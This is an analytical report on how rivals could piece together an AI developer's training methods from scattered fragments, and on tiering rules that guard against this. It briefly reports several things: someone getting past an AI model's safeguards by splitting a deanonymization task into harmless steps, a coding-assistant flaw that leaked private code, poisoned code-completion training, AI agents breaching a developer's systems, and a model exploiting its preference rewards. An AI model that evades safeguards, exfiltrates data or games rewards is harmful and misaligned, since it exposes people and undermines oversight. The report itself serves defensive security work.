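Frank said the participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The participants also acknowledged that they had an advantage over the wartime designers at Los Alamos, because they knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of new scientific literature to read.

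The government still withholds the report's bibliography, although the participants used only unclassified publications. This resembles Quist's argument for classifying an expert's compilation. The censors also removed details the participants had recorded about possible security leaks in the open literature.

An AI developer can check its guesses far more easily than the Nth Country physicists, who could never test their work. DeepSeek, for example, could measure R1-Zero's accuracy throughout training. Such checks make AI methods easier to reconstruct, but only for a competitor that can afford to run them.

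### Tacit knowledge and failed experiments

A design on paper is also far from a finished product. The laboratory's report estimated that plants to make the nuclear material typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Frank rejected the popular idea that a few stolen pages could transfer the secret of the bomb, because understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints.

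Sociologists call part of this understanding tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in which explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down and perhaps cannot, so they usually pass it on in person. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

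In AI, an unwritten lesson may be a single number. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most public versions of PPO, but nearly matched it with the setting at 1.0. A competitor who learned from a log that a developer used PPO might try the default, get poor results and conclude that the clue was useless.

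The order and length of training stages can matter just as much. In R1's final stage, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit these rewards when trained on them for longer. An outsider who knew every stage but not this limit could spoil the run.

DeepSeek published these lessons, but most developers don't publish theirs. The final training run for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model cost a reported $5.6 million, which excluded previous research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The gap shows how little of a developer's spending goes into the run that outsiders hear about, though it doesn't measure spending on failed experiments, because the hardware served many purposes.

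Training data can be equally hard to reconstruct. DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic to train R1's reasoning. It collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that did not publish the tests they used to judge solutions, so it had another of its models write programs that generated new tests. It discarded tests that rejected correct solutions and selected ones that caught faulty solutions. A rival could learn from one sentence that DeepSeek used programming competitions, but would still have to collect the problems and then generate and filter the tests.

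Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe could still sell it to a company that has them, or use part of it to fill a particular gap.

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the value of everything that outsiders miss. Buck guesses that access to one leading company's private information would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company employees Buck asked gave similar estimates. This estimate is for a well-connected researcher who often hears industry rumours, so most outsiders would gain more.

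Buck thinks algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important part of this advantage. Models with public weights are not far behind the best closed ones, and they reveal a good deal about how training works. Buck concedes in a footnote that this comparison may understate the gap in algorithms, because developers probably trained many of the public models on outputs from stronger ones.

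Employees know much more about safety training than outsiders do. Almost nothing is public about how leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities. Buck would also like to know more about how companies train their reasoning models, even though several developers have reproduced the basic method.

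The estimate measures how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not its value to a competitor. An exact data mixture might contribute little to safety research but save a competitor months of work. Buck mentions some commercially useful secrets that insiders knew first. Anthropic and OpenAI staff knew how to balance model size against the amount of training data before Google DeepMind published the rule. OpenAI staff also learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A company that knows such a negative result can avoid an expensive mistake, but its public products may not reveal the result.

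Secrets also seem to last longer before a product launch than after it. OpenAI was working on o1 at least ten months before its release, and DeepSeek published its paper four months after the release. Buck expects competition to shorten delays before launch for now, but thinks they could grow if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself.

### How developers with less computing keep up

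Epoch AI examines how companies compete with rivals that have about ten times as much computing power. These companies can make their own discoveries, reproduce those of others, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Reconstructing a method from fragments is one way to reproduce others' discoveries, along with gossip and hiring.

Epoch AI doubts that reproduction can close a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while its rival kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works despite other companies' discoveries. Larger companies can also copy smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models.

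Hiring can also bring tacit knowledge to both smaller and larger companies. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the largest companies can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Distillation looks more promising for a company that is behind, because the company can gain some of a model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have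 collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get several times more out of its computing power but does not make up for having ten times less of it. The evidence is patchy, and the savings vary greatly between tests. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to build its own reinforcement learning system. Even so, the original developer cannot fully protect its model's capabilities by keeping the training method secret, because others can distill them. OpenAI guarded against both distillation and reconstruction of its method when it hid o1's chains of thought.

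### Which methods are exposed

A method is easiest to reproduce when its effect is visible, its central idea is simple and a competitor can test variations cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

| Kind of method | Example | Exposure to reconstruction from fragments |
|---|---|---|
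| Simple idea with a visible effect | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | High for a rival with a strong base model and enough computing |
| Choice among a few known options | Number format or optimiser | High if a fragment names it or the rival can test each option |
| Long process with many interacting parts | Building and filtering a large dataset | Low from public material, higher from internal code and records |
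| Training whose results are hard to score | Character training | Low, because a rival cannot easily tell when it has found the method |

Companies seldom publish the lessons of failed experiments, and outsiders can rarely infer them from finished models. But an intruder who collected enough of a company's error logs, abandoned code and messages might learn which approaches to avoid, even if no file described the method that eventually worked.

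In the twelve-asset example, the job posting for subject experts (F), the data vendor's invoice (E) and the list of evaluation names (G) might together show that the developer is writing difficult chemistry questions for reinforcement learning. A rival could copy the idea but would still have to write the questions and find a reliable way to check the answers. The configuration fragment (C) is more dangerous if it contains a setting that took the developer months to find, because a rival already using the same algorithm could copy that setting in minutes.

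## How AI tools and broad internal access make assembly cheaper

A rival can copy a setting in minutes, but it first has to find the right file among thousands and recognise what the setting does. When governments were arguing about compilations, only skilled people could do this, and they worked slowly. Language models now do much of the reading for a few dollars, and companies' internal AI tools can search material that was once kept in separate departments.

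### The steps of assembly

Assembling a mosaic means finding relevant fragments, linking those about the same thing, working out what they mean together, and checking whether the result is true. The people who tried to predict DeepSeek's V4 from the company's code and papers could do the first three, but they could not check their guesses until DeepSeek published its report.

The most closely studied use of finding and linking pieces of information is identifying anonymous people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Other researchers matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to named profiles on a public film site. Such attacks needed data already arranged in tables. Ordinary written comments were safer because a skilled investigator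 had to read them and would do so only for an important target, a protection the paper calls practical obscurity.

Their own method spares the attacker most of the reading. A language model first extracts clues such as occupation, interests and writing style from a person's posts. The system then turns each person's clues into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest. A stronger model compares these candidates and picks the most likely match. The system gives this choice a confidence score, and the attacker ignores any guess that scores too low.

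Using embeddings to shortlist likely matches makes it affordable to compare documents across a large collection. A company with 10,000 documents has about 50 million possible pairs. If a model could compare two documents for one cent, comparing every pair would cost about $500,000. If embeddings first picked the 20 closest matches for each document, the model would make 200,000 comparisons for $2,000.

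Embeddings group documents about similar subjects, so they are probably better at finding fragments that repeat one another than fragments that complete one another. A data vendor's invoice and a list of evaluation names may together reveal a training project, but they look so different that an embedding search starting from one might not find the other.

### Experiments on identifying people

Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI agents could identify people by searching the web. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an agent. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67 per cent) and the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer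 in 86. When it did name someone, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they are easier to identify than most. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agents identified 25 to 52 per cent of the people, and 72 to 90 per cent of the agents' guesses were right. But the paper appeared in February 2026, and models have become considerably more capable since.

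Another test is closer to the problem of research secrets. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, with some details redacted to protect their privacy. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 of them and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, while the other two contradicted the transcripts. They had no answer key, so these figures are less certain than those for Hacker News.

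Li had earlier identified six scientists from 24 of the same interviews by matching the projects they described to published papers. Li got past the AI model's safeguards by dividing the work into individually harmless tasks, so the safeguards had the same weakness as a reviewer who rates documents one at a time. Lermen and colleagues did not need to divide the work.

They also ran a larger test without web search, which let them measure each stage separately. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of guesses were right, older matching techniques linked 0.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. Embeddings alone linked 4.4 per cent. Adding a model that reasoned about the shortlisted profiles raised this to 45.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from this reasoning.

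The same system did much worse on people who had commented in different film communities on Reddit, linking 2.8 per cent of them. Comments about films may contain too little information for any model to identify who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at lower cost. The lower cost also weakens the argument for classifying compilations that take substantial effort to reproduce, because an adversary may no longer need that effort.

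The tests show that AI can find and link information with little effort, but they are weaker evidence that it can reconstruct a training method. In the larger test, every person's true profile was among the candidates. A rival has no list of complete recipes that includes the right one, so it has to construct the candidates itself from fragments, many of which will belong to experiments the developer abandoned.

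### False matches and the cost of checking

Accuracy falls sharply when most searches have no right answer. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 accounts, but only ten belong to people with a LinkedIn profile. If the Hacker News agent still guessed wrongly about 7 per cent of the time, it would give about seven right names and about 74 wrong ones. At the stricter threshold from the larger test, it would give four or five right names and about as many wrong ones. The attacker still could not trust any single match, because about half would be false.

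A search through a developer's files would have the same difficulty, because most pairs of files have no sensitive connection. A configuration fragment and an error log may mention the same layer because they come from the same training run or because the company uses that layer in every model, and the AI tool can write a convincing explanation in either case.

The harm from a false match depends on how much time or money it takes to check. Someone who thinks they have identified a forum user can probably check the match against other public pages in half an hour. In the earlier example of a recipe with six design choices, a rival needed a $50,000 training run to test one candidate. Lermen and colleagues would have paid at most $132 to run their agent on the 33 interviews, which produced 11 names. If a rival obtained 11 leads about a recipe as cheaply, testing them all would still cost $550,000.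 The rival would waste $100,000 of that if two leads were false, and $275,000, more than a quarter of its $1 million budget, if half were false.

AI has therefore eased the early steps much more than the last one. dprkay's AI-assisted guesses about METR's unnamed models, for example, remain unconfirmed. An intruder inside the company could check a guess against the developer's own results without training anything, because the files that contain settings may sit near files that record how well those settings worked.

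### How US agencies treat AI and unclassified data

American defence officials raised the problem early. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) reports on a public talk by Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led Task Force Lima, the generative AI study group in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Someone asked Lugo whether a language model might combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal something classified. He had already answered that question about five times that day.

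Lugo could not yet say officially that this was a problem, but was fairly confident it could happen, because people already combined data this way without AI. Language models did it faster and with far more material. They might combine scattered details about a military unit to work out where it would be and when, or infer more from maintenance manuals than intended.

Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust the result, since a model draws on such varied material that its answer might not be real. Given that doubt, if officials classify an answer because it happens to be right, they confirm it to everyone who sees the marking, but if they leave it unclassified, it may spread.

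The task force was preparing a classification guide for language models, and Lugo said the mission would not be complete without it. That December, when the office recommended closing the task force, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) did not mention the guide but listed "classification by aggregation" among the security concerns that still needed research.

By 2026, ordinary staff training included the general warning. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* tells employees that unclassified information may become more sensitive, or even classified, when combined. The more detailed rules on AI focus on what people put into a system. The March notice from ISOO, which oversees classification, forbids agency staff to enter classified information or "controlled unclassified information" into systems that lack approval for it. Controlled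 unclassified information is not classified, but a law or policy requires its protection.

This rule would not stop an employee from giving an outside AI tool a hundred unrestricted documents and receiving an answer that ought to be secret. The notice also describes systems that take in a wide range of outside material but do not pass on what users tell them. Such a system can still combine a user's fragments for that user. In September ISOO (2026) listed the required elements of every agency's programme for controlled unclassified information, from marking and training to annual inspections, and none of them deals with combinations of information.

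The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school gives an example of what such rules can miss. A satellite image of a field may not need classification, but adding the date, time, location and the satellite's orbit can make the combination highly classified. The institute warns that badly configured AI search tools may worsen both under-classification and over-classification. These tools split documents into short passages and give a model the ones that seem relevant to a question, so a passage may reach the model without the surrounding text that made it harmless or sensitive.

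The Pentagon is now using AI to help decide what to classify. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, a memorandum issued in October orders a small trial within six months, using a set of Air Force tools called ACME. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions, which human officials have made until now. The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

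Faster review could reduce over-classification, but Lawrence notes that it could also speed up the aggregate effect, in which an adversary infers secrets from data that the department has declassified piece by piece. A system that stored every decision might track past releases better than a human reviewer. But it would help with combinations only if its designers made it compare each new item with earlier releases, and the article does not describe such a check. The completed reference would also be a very sensitive compilation, since it would show what the department considers secret.

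### Assistants that see more than their users

AI developers have similar tools internally. A coding assistant works better if it can search all the company's code or has been trained on it. This gives the assistant wider access than any single user has, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that its suggestions may include sensitive methods from files the user has no permission to open.

In the twelve-asset example, suppose an engineer is allowed to read the error log (D) but not the configuration fragment (C). The engineer asks an AI assistant why a job failed. The assistant reads both files and explains that a certain layer became unstable in a short number format. The engineer now knows which part of the model uses that format, without opening the configuration file or trying to learn this. If the company keeps a record of the conversation, it also has the connection written down in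 one place.

The evidence for this risk is still limited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about it, but do not describe a case in which a developer lost a training method this way. Their closest example is CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant. An attacker could use it to extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. This shows that an assistant can expose restricted code, although it involved a deliberate attack and not an employee's innocent question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which researchers tampered with the training data of code-completion tools so that they suggested insecure code, which is a different problem from revealing secrets.

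An assistant trained on internal files might also learn a fact that no single file contains. Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that this was possible in principle. They trained a language model on statements that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without seeing the distances again, even though no training document named it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns, and the models in the study are now old.

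If an AI assistant searches a developer's files when someone asks a question, the developer can limit the search to files that person may open. But if the developer has trained the assistant on those files, it cannot easily separate what the assistant learned from each one.

### Forgotten copies

A company that restricts a sensitive file also has to deal with its copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that copies in chats, notebooks and old repositories often have weaker protection than the main copy, and that people may keep them by accident. Some are in experimental branches, separate versions of a program that engineers create to try something out. Saved versions of partly trained models may also contain sensitive methods. Extra copies contributed to data breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

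This makes Quist's remedy, protecting a key piece, harder to apply. Suppose the company decides to restrict the configuration fragment, which exists in 20 copies. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has about a 36 per cent chance of finding them all. A single missed copy, such as an old branch that everyone can read, would be enough to complete the combination.

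People used to forget old copies because they were hard to find, and thieves had trouble finding them too. A company-wide search tool finds an old branch as easily as a current one. But it may not show that the branch is out of date, so it can also lead an intruder to a setting that the developer tried and rejected.

Automatic transcription adds to the written material that people can combine. Two researchers may discuss a method in a meeting without writing anything down. If software records and transcribes the meeting, their conversation becomes a searchable document, possibly with the same access rules as every other meeting transcript.

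### One account that opens many collections

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are especially concerned about stolen passwords and access keys because insights are spread across so many systems, and one set of credentials may open several of them. They cite an earlier RAND finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contain an unprotected credential. At that rate, a team that saved 200 changes a week would expose about one credential a week, although a company with good security should do better.

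Experts RAND consulted thought even the least capable attackers could feasibly use exposed credentials. RAND defines this group as roughly equivalent to one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. Such a person might not recognise anything valuable in a folder of error logs, but lack of expertise would be less of an obstacle if an AI model read the logs.

The table shows how many combinations are available to people with different access to the twelve assets. The counts apply if the company's business systems hold the data vendor's invoice (E), the storage support ticket (I) and the maintenance calendar (J), and its research systems hold the configuration fragment (C), the error log (D) and the list of evaluation names (G).

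| Reader | Assets available | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with public material | 6 | 57 |
| Intruder in the business systems | 9 | 502 |
| Someone whose account also opens the research systems | 12 | 4,083 |

Adding three assets multiplies the number of groups by about nine, and adding another three multiplies it by about eight. Most of these groups probably reveal nothing, so the number of groups does not measure how many secrets the reader could learn. The intruder in the business systems still has only one of the three assets that reveal where the company uses its number format (A, C and D), but has two of the three that suggest the company is writing chemistry questions for reinforcement learning (E, F and G). A copy of the evaluation list in an email would supply the third.

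### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, entered the business systems of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) connects Cathedral with DOGE, the US government's former cost-cutting body. Cathedral said its agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those the agents reached.

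In *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the Peruvian news site Crónica Viva gives details from a Cathedral report that The Washington Post had reviewed. The startup's AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but told the Post that the researchers had seen only limited internal information, all related to IT, sales and human resources. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

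Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the intrusion's implications for national security. Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

Other companies have the same problem as Anthropic. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

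### Whether business records could reveal research methods

Neither company's account shows that the intrusion exposed any of Anthropic's research methods. The accounts also don't identify which meetings the transcripts covered or which Slack channels the agents could read. If the transcripts and channels belonged only to sales and human resources, they may have contained little about training.

Records of the same kinds could still reveal something about research at another company, or in a larger intrusion. The table gives some possibilities.

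| Type of record | What it might reveal | What would usually be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcript | Which methods a team uses or has abandoned | Exact settings, unless someone read them out |
| Chat messages | Project names, failed jobs and requests for help | The code and full results |
| Job offer | Which team a named researcher will join | Whether the team will use that person's methods |
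| Salary list | Which skills the company pays most for | What the highest-paid people are working on |

Job offers are better examples of fragments than transcripts or chat messages, which could disclose a method by themselves. If one did, the company gave it too low a tier. Suppose an offer shows that a researcher who wrote a public paper on an optimiser will join the team that pretrains the company's largest models. Together, the offer and the paper suggest that the company wants to use the technique at full scale, though it may have hired the researcher for some other skill. An AI tool could match every name in a stolen set of offers to published papers with little effort, much as Lermen and colleagues' agent matched scientists to their work, but a rival would still have to find out which matches pointed to methods the company planned to use.

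Personnel records might help a rival more by showing whom to approach. Participants in RAND's workshop consistently considered human intelligence, which includes bribery and drawing out secrets in conversation, the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. From a list of teams and salaries, a rival could learn who probably knows a method and how much it would have to offer to hire them. The rival could then obtain both the method and the unwritten knowledge needed to use it, without reconstructing either from fragments.

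## Tiering rules that take combinations into account

How much material a thief or a search tool can combine depends on each file's tier. Companies usually assign tiers one file at a time, and published guidance for AI developers mostly follows the same approach. A developer that wants its tiers to account for combinations can choose among several rules. Depending on the rule, it might restrict nine of the twelve assets in the worked example, or only two.

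### What current labels and frameworks cover

Many organisations already have a rule for mixed collections. Harvard University's *Risk Classification* uses a "high watermark", which gives a system the level of the most sensitive data it stores. South Plains College applies the same principle to groups of information assets, but warns that a broad group may end up with unnecessary controls.

The high watermark can also protect too little. It takes the largest of the zeros that Quist added up, and the result is still zero. A folder that holds both payroll lists gets no more protection than either list had alone.

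The formal labels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe also apply to individual insights and documents. A company can attach the label to a file so that its software can, for example, stop people from copying the file to unmanaged cloud storage. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels, the operating system also tags copies, exports and other files derived from a sensitive one. These tags pass on sensitivity that a file already has, so a report that combined two files from the lowest tier would not inherit a tag.

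The labelling measure has no provision for combinations, but two of RAND's other measures partly address them. In one, a company gives its sensitive bodies of research code names and treats the list that explains the names as sensitive, which protects the link between each name and the research it refers to. In the other, its build systems assemble a method's components only when a job needs them, then remove the result or restrict access to it, so the complete set is available only briefly.

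*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter security. SL5 is the highest of RAND's security levels, intended to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The critical assets listed in its preliminary draft are the most capable models, their inputs and outputs, and research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models.

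The draft's five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, apply to jobs, not documents. A company assigns each position a level based on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Higher levels bring deeper background checks, closer monitoring and more obligations. For example, staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions to a separate document.

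A recruiter who writes job postings and an accountant who files data vendors' invoices would probably both be at SenL-1, because neither needs access to the models. An analyst who could see the postings, the invoices and the list of evaluations might also be at SenL-1. The draft has no rule that raises a position's level because of what its holder could piece together.

Thiergart and colleagues do address another kind of combination, which they call a composition attack. An attacker might smuggle data out of AI chips by combining operations that the company has authorised individually. To prevent this, the chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the chip could run only larger blocks of code that the company has checked for leaks, both singly and in combination. The draft has no similar check for documents.

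It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs staff legitimately need. A limit low enough to stop someone from copying the weights would hardly delay a configuration fragment, which is much smaller.

Developers' own frameworks concentrate on model weights but also mention other assets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets, but not training methods. OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the framework in May that the document covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting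 the Preparedness Framework in August, so that framework's scope may have changed.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security aim of the company's stricter safeguards as preventing people from illicitly obtaining model weights. The security recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also concern the theft or modification of weights. But the company says it will redact sensitive details, including details of its training methods, from its published risk reports, so it evidently considers those methods worth protecting.

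Neither company mentions combinations when it states what it protects. Both frameworks mainly concern catastrophic or systemic risks, not trade secrets, and either company may have stricter unpublished rules.

Once AI can automate much of Anthropic's research, the company plans to centralise logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. The archive should make theft easier to detect, but it would also put fragments from many teams in one place. A sensitivity rating based only on the most sensitive log in the archive could be too low.

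### Four revealing sets among the twelve assets

To compare the possible rules, suppose the developer in the worked example reviews its twelve assets before publishing any of them and finds four revealing sets.

| Revealing set | What the assets show together |
|---|---|
| Number-format posting, optimiser paper, configuration fragment (A, B, C) | The developer's largest training runs combine this optimiser with this number format |
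| Number-format posting, error log (A, D) | The developer is already training an unreleased model in this format |
| Data invoice, posting for subject experts, evaluation list (E, F, G) | The developer is writing chemistry questions for reinforcement learning |
| Data invoice, blog post on filtering, storage ticket (E, H, I) | How much of the data it buys the developer throws away |

The maintenance calendar (J), the open-source utility (K) and the public model documentation (L) are in none of the sets.

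In an earlier hypothetical example, the posting, the configuration fragment and the log (A, C and D) together show which parts of the model use the format. That group needs no separate row for now because it contains both A and D. Withholding either one to protect the second set would also keep the larger group incomplete, unless the withheld item were already public.

### What each rule would restrict

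The most cautious rule is to move every asset that appears in a revealing set to a higher tier and not publish it. The developer would move nine assets, A to I. It had intended to publish six of the twelve, but could now publish only the utility and the model documentation. Recruiters could not advertise for either kind of specialist. This rule is easy to apply once the developer has listed the sets, but it restricts many assets that contribute to only one of them.

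Alternatively, the developer could raise only a key piece of each set, in line with the keystone principle. The job posting (A) is in the first two sets and the invoice (E) is in the other two, so if both were withheld, someone could collect all ten remaining assets without completing any set. Withholding one asset would not be enough, because the set containing A and D shares no asset with the set containing E, F and G.

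A developer that preferred to label the association would leave all twelve assets in the lowest tier and restrict any document, folder or search index that joins the members of a set. How well this works depends on which members of each set are already public, as A, B, F and H would be if the developer published them as planned.

- The first set has only the configuration fragment (C) left, so anyone who opens that file can complete it.
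- The second has only the error log (D) left, with the same result.
- The third still has two internal members, the invoice (E) and the evaluation list (G). They are in separate systems, so restricting any index that covers both would help.
- The fourth also has two, the invoice (E) and the storage ticket (I), but both are in the business systems. The developer would have to restrict those systems or move one of the files.

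Labelling the association alone therefore protects only one of the four facts. When only one member of a set is still unpublished, that member is sensitive by itself.

The last option is to restrict any collection above a certain size. Of the 4,083 collections of two or more assets, 1,896 contain a revealing set. If the developer restricted collections of six or more, it would miss 302 of these, including the one made up of only the posting and the log. It would also restrict 916 collections that contain no revealing set. No other size limit would separate the two kinds, because some pairs of assets reveal a secret while some collections of ten reveal nothing.

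A size limit makes more sense for records of one type. In the earlier example of monthly invoices, any nine of the twelve revealed the annual total, so the number of invoices was what mattered. The twelve assets are too different from one another for their number to mean much.

| Rule | Assets raised | Result for the four sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every asset in a revealing set | 9 | All four broken | Stops most planned publications |
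| Raise a key piece of each set | 2 | All four broken | Fails if the key piece leaks or is already public |
| Label the association or index | 0 | One protected after the planned publications | Does not stop people who can get the pieces separately |
| Restrict collections of six or more | 0 | None broken, since each has two or three members | Restricts large harmless collections |

### Finding the fewest assets to withhold

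Choosing key pieces is a known mathematical problem. Given a list of sets, a hitting set is a group of items that includes at least one member of every set on the list. The minimum hitting set is the smallest such group. For the developer, each asset i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the developer withholds the asset and 0 if it does not. The task is to

minimise Σ xᵢ, with Σ xᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of each revealing set

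For assets that are already public, xᵢ has to be 0, because withholding them would achieve nothing. This can change the answer considerably. If the job posting (A) is public, the first set shrinks to B and C, and the second to D alone. The developer then has to withhold the log (D), either the paper (B) or the configuration fragment (C), and at least one more asset for the other two sets. That makes at least three assets, and withholding the configuration fragment, the log and the invoice (C, D and E) is enough. It is still enough if the developer has published all six of the assets it intended for the public.

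A person can solve this example by hand, and a computer could check all 4,096 possible choices instantly. But the number of choices grows quickly with the number of documents. A company with 10,000 documents has about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten of them. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a hitting set of a given size exists is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large group of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

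A particular company's list may still be easy to solve. In the example, no set combines assets from A to D with assets from E to I, so the developer can solve the two groups separately. Many real lists would probably divide this way, since a secret about number formats and a secret about data purchases tend to involve different files.

For a list that does not divide neatly, there is a simple approximate method, known as a greedy algorithm:

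1. Count how many unbroken sets each asset belongs to.
2. Withhold the asset with the highest count.
3. Cross out the sets it breaks, and repeat until none are left.

At the start of the example, the posting (A) and the invoice (E) are each in two sets, and every other asset is in at most one. The method picks A and E, in either order, then stops with the best possible answer.

The greedy method can also withhold more assets than necessary. Suppose there are six revealing sets. A design document is in the first three, a test report is in the last three, and a meeting note is in four, two from each half. The greedy method withholds the note first because that breaks the most sets. One set in each half is still intact, so it then withholds both the document and the report, for a total of three assets when those two would have been enough.

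For n revealing sets, the greedy answer is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times as large as the best one. With 100 sets, this limit is about 5.2, although the method usually does much better.

### Counting the cost of withholding

Withholding one asset can be more disruptive than withholding several others. A job posting that doesn't name the number format attracts the wrong applicants, while few people outside the accounts department need to see an invoice. The developer can give each asset a weight cᵢ for how disruptive withholding it would be, and minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ instead of the number of assets withheld.

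Suppose it scores, in points, what it would lose by withholding each item, including time and publicity. The number-format posting (A) scores 8, the optimiser paper (B) 6 and the configuration fragment (C) 5. The error log (D) scores only 2 because neutral codes can replace its layer names. The invoice (E) scores 1, the experts posting (F) 7, the evaluation list (G) 2, the blog post (H) 3 and the storage ticket (I) 1.

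| Assets withheld | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Posting and invoice (A, E) | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Configuration fragment, log and invoice (C, D, E) | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
| Configuration fragment, log, evaluation list and storage ticket (C, D, G, I) | 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10 |
| All nine assets in revealing sets | 35 |

The option with the lowest score withholds three assets instead of two, but lets the developer advertise the job. If withholding the posting added less than 7 points, withholding the posting and the invoice would have a lower total. The scores are rough guesses, so a one-point difference should not decide between options. The gap between 8 and 35 points is much firmer evidence against raising everything.

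The greedy method needs only a small change. At each step it withholds the asset with the fewest points per unbroken set. In this example it chooses the invoice at half a point per set, then the log at 2 points, then the configuration fragment at 5. This selection is again the best answer. The limit on the method's error is the same as before, but now applies to the total points of the withheld assets.

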